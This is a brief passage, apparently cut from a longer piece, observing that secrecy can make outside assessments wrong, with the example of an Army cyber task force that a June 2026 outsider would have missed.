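Secrecy could make that judgement wrong. An outsider who listed the Army's cyber agents in June 2026 would have missed Task Force Lexington, which was two months old and had already trained its first agents.
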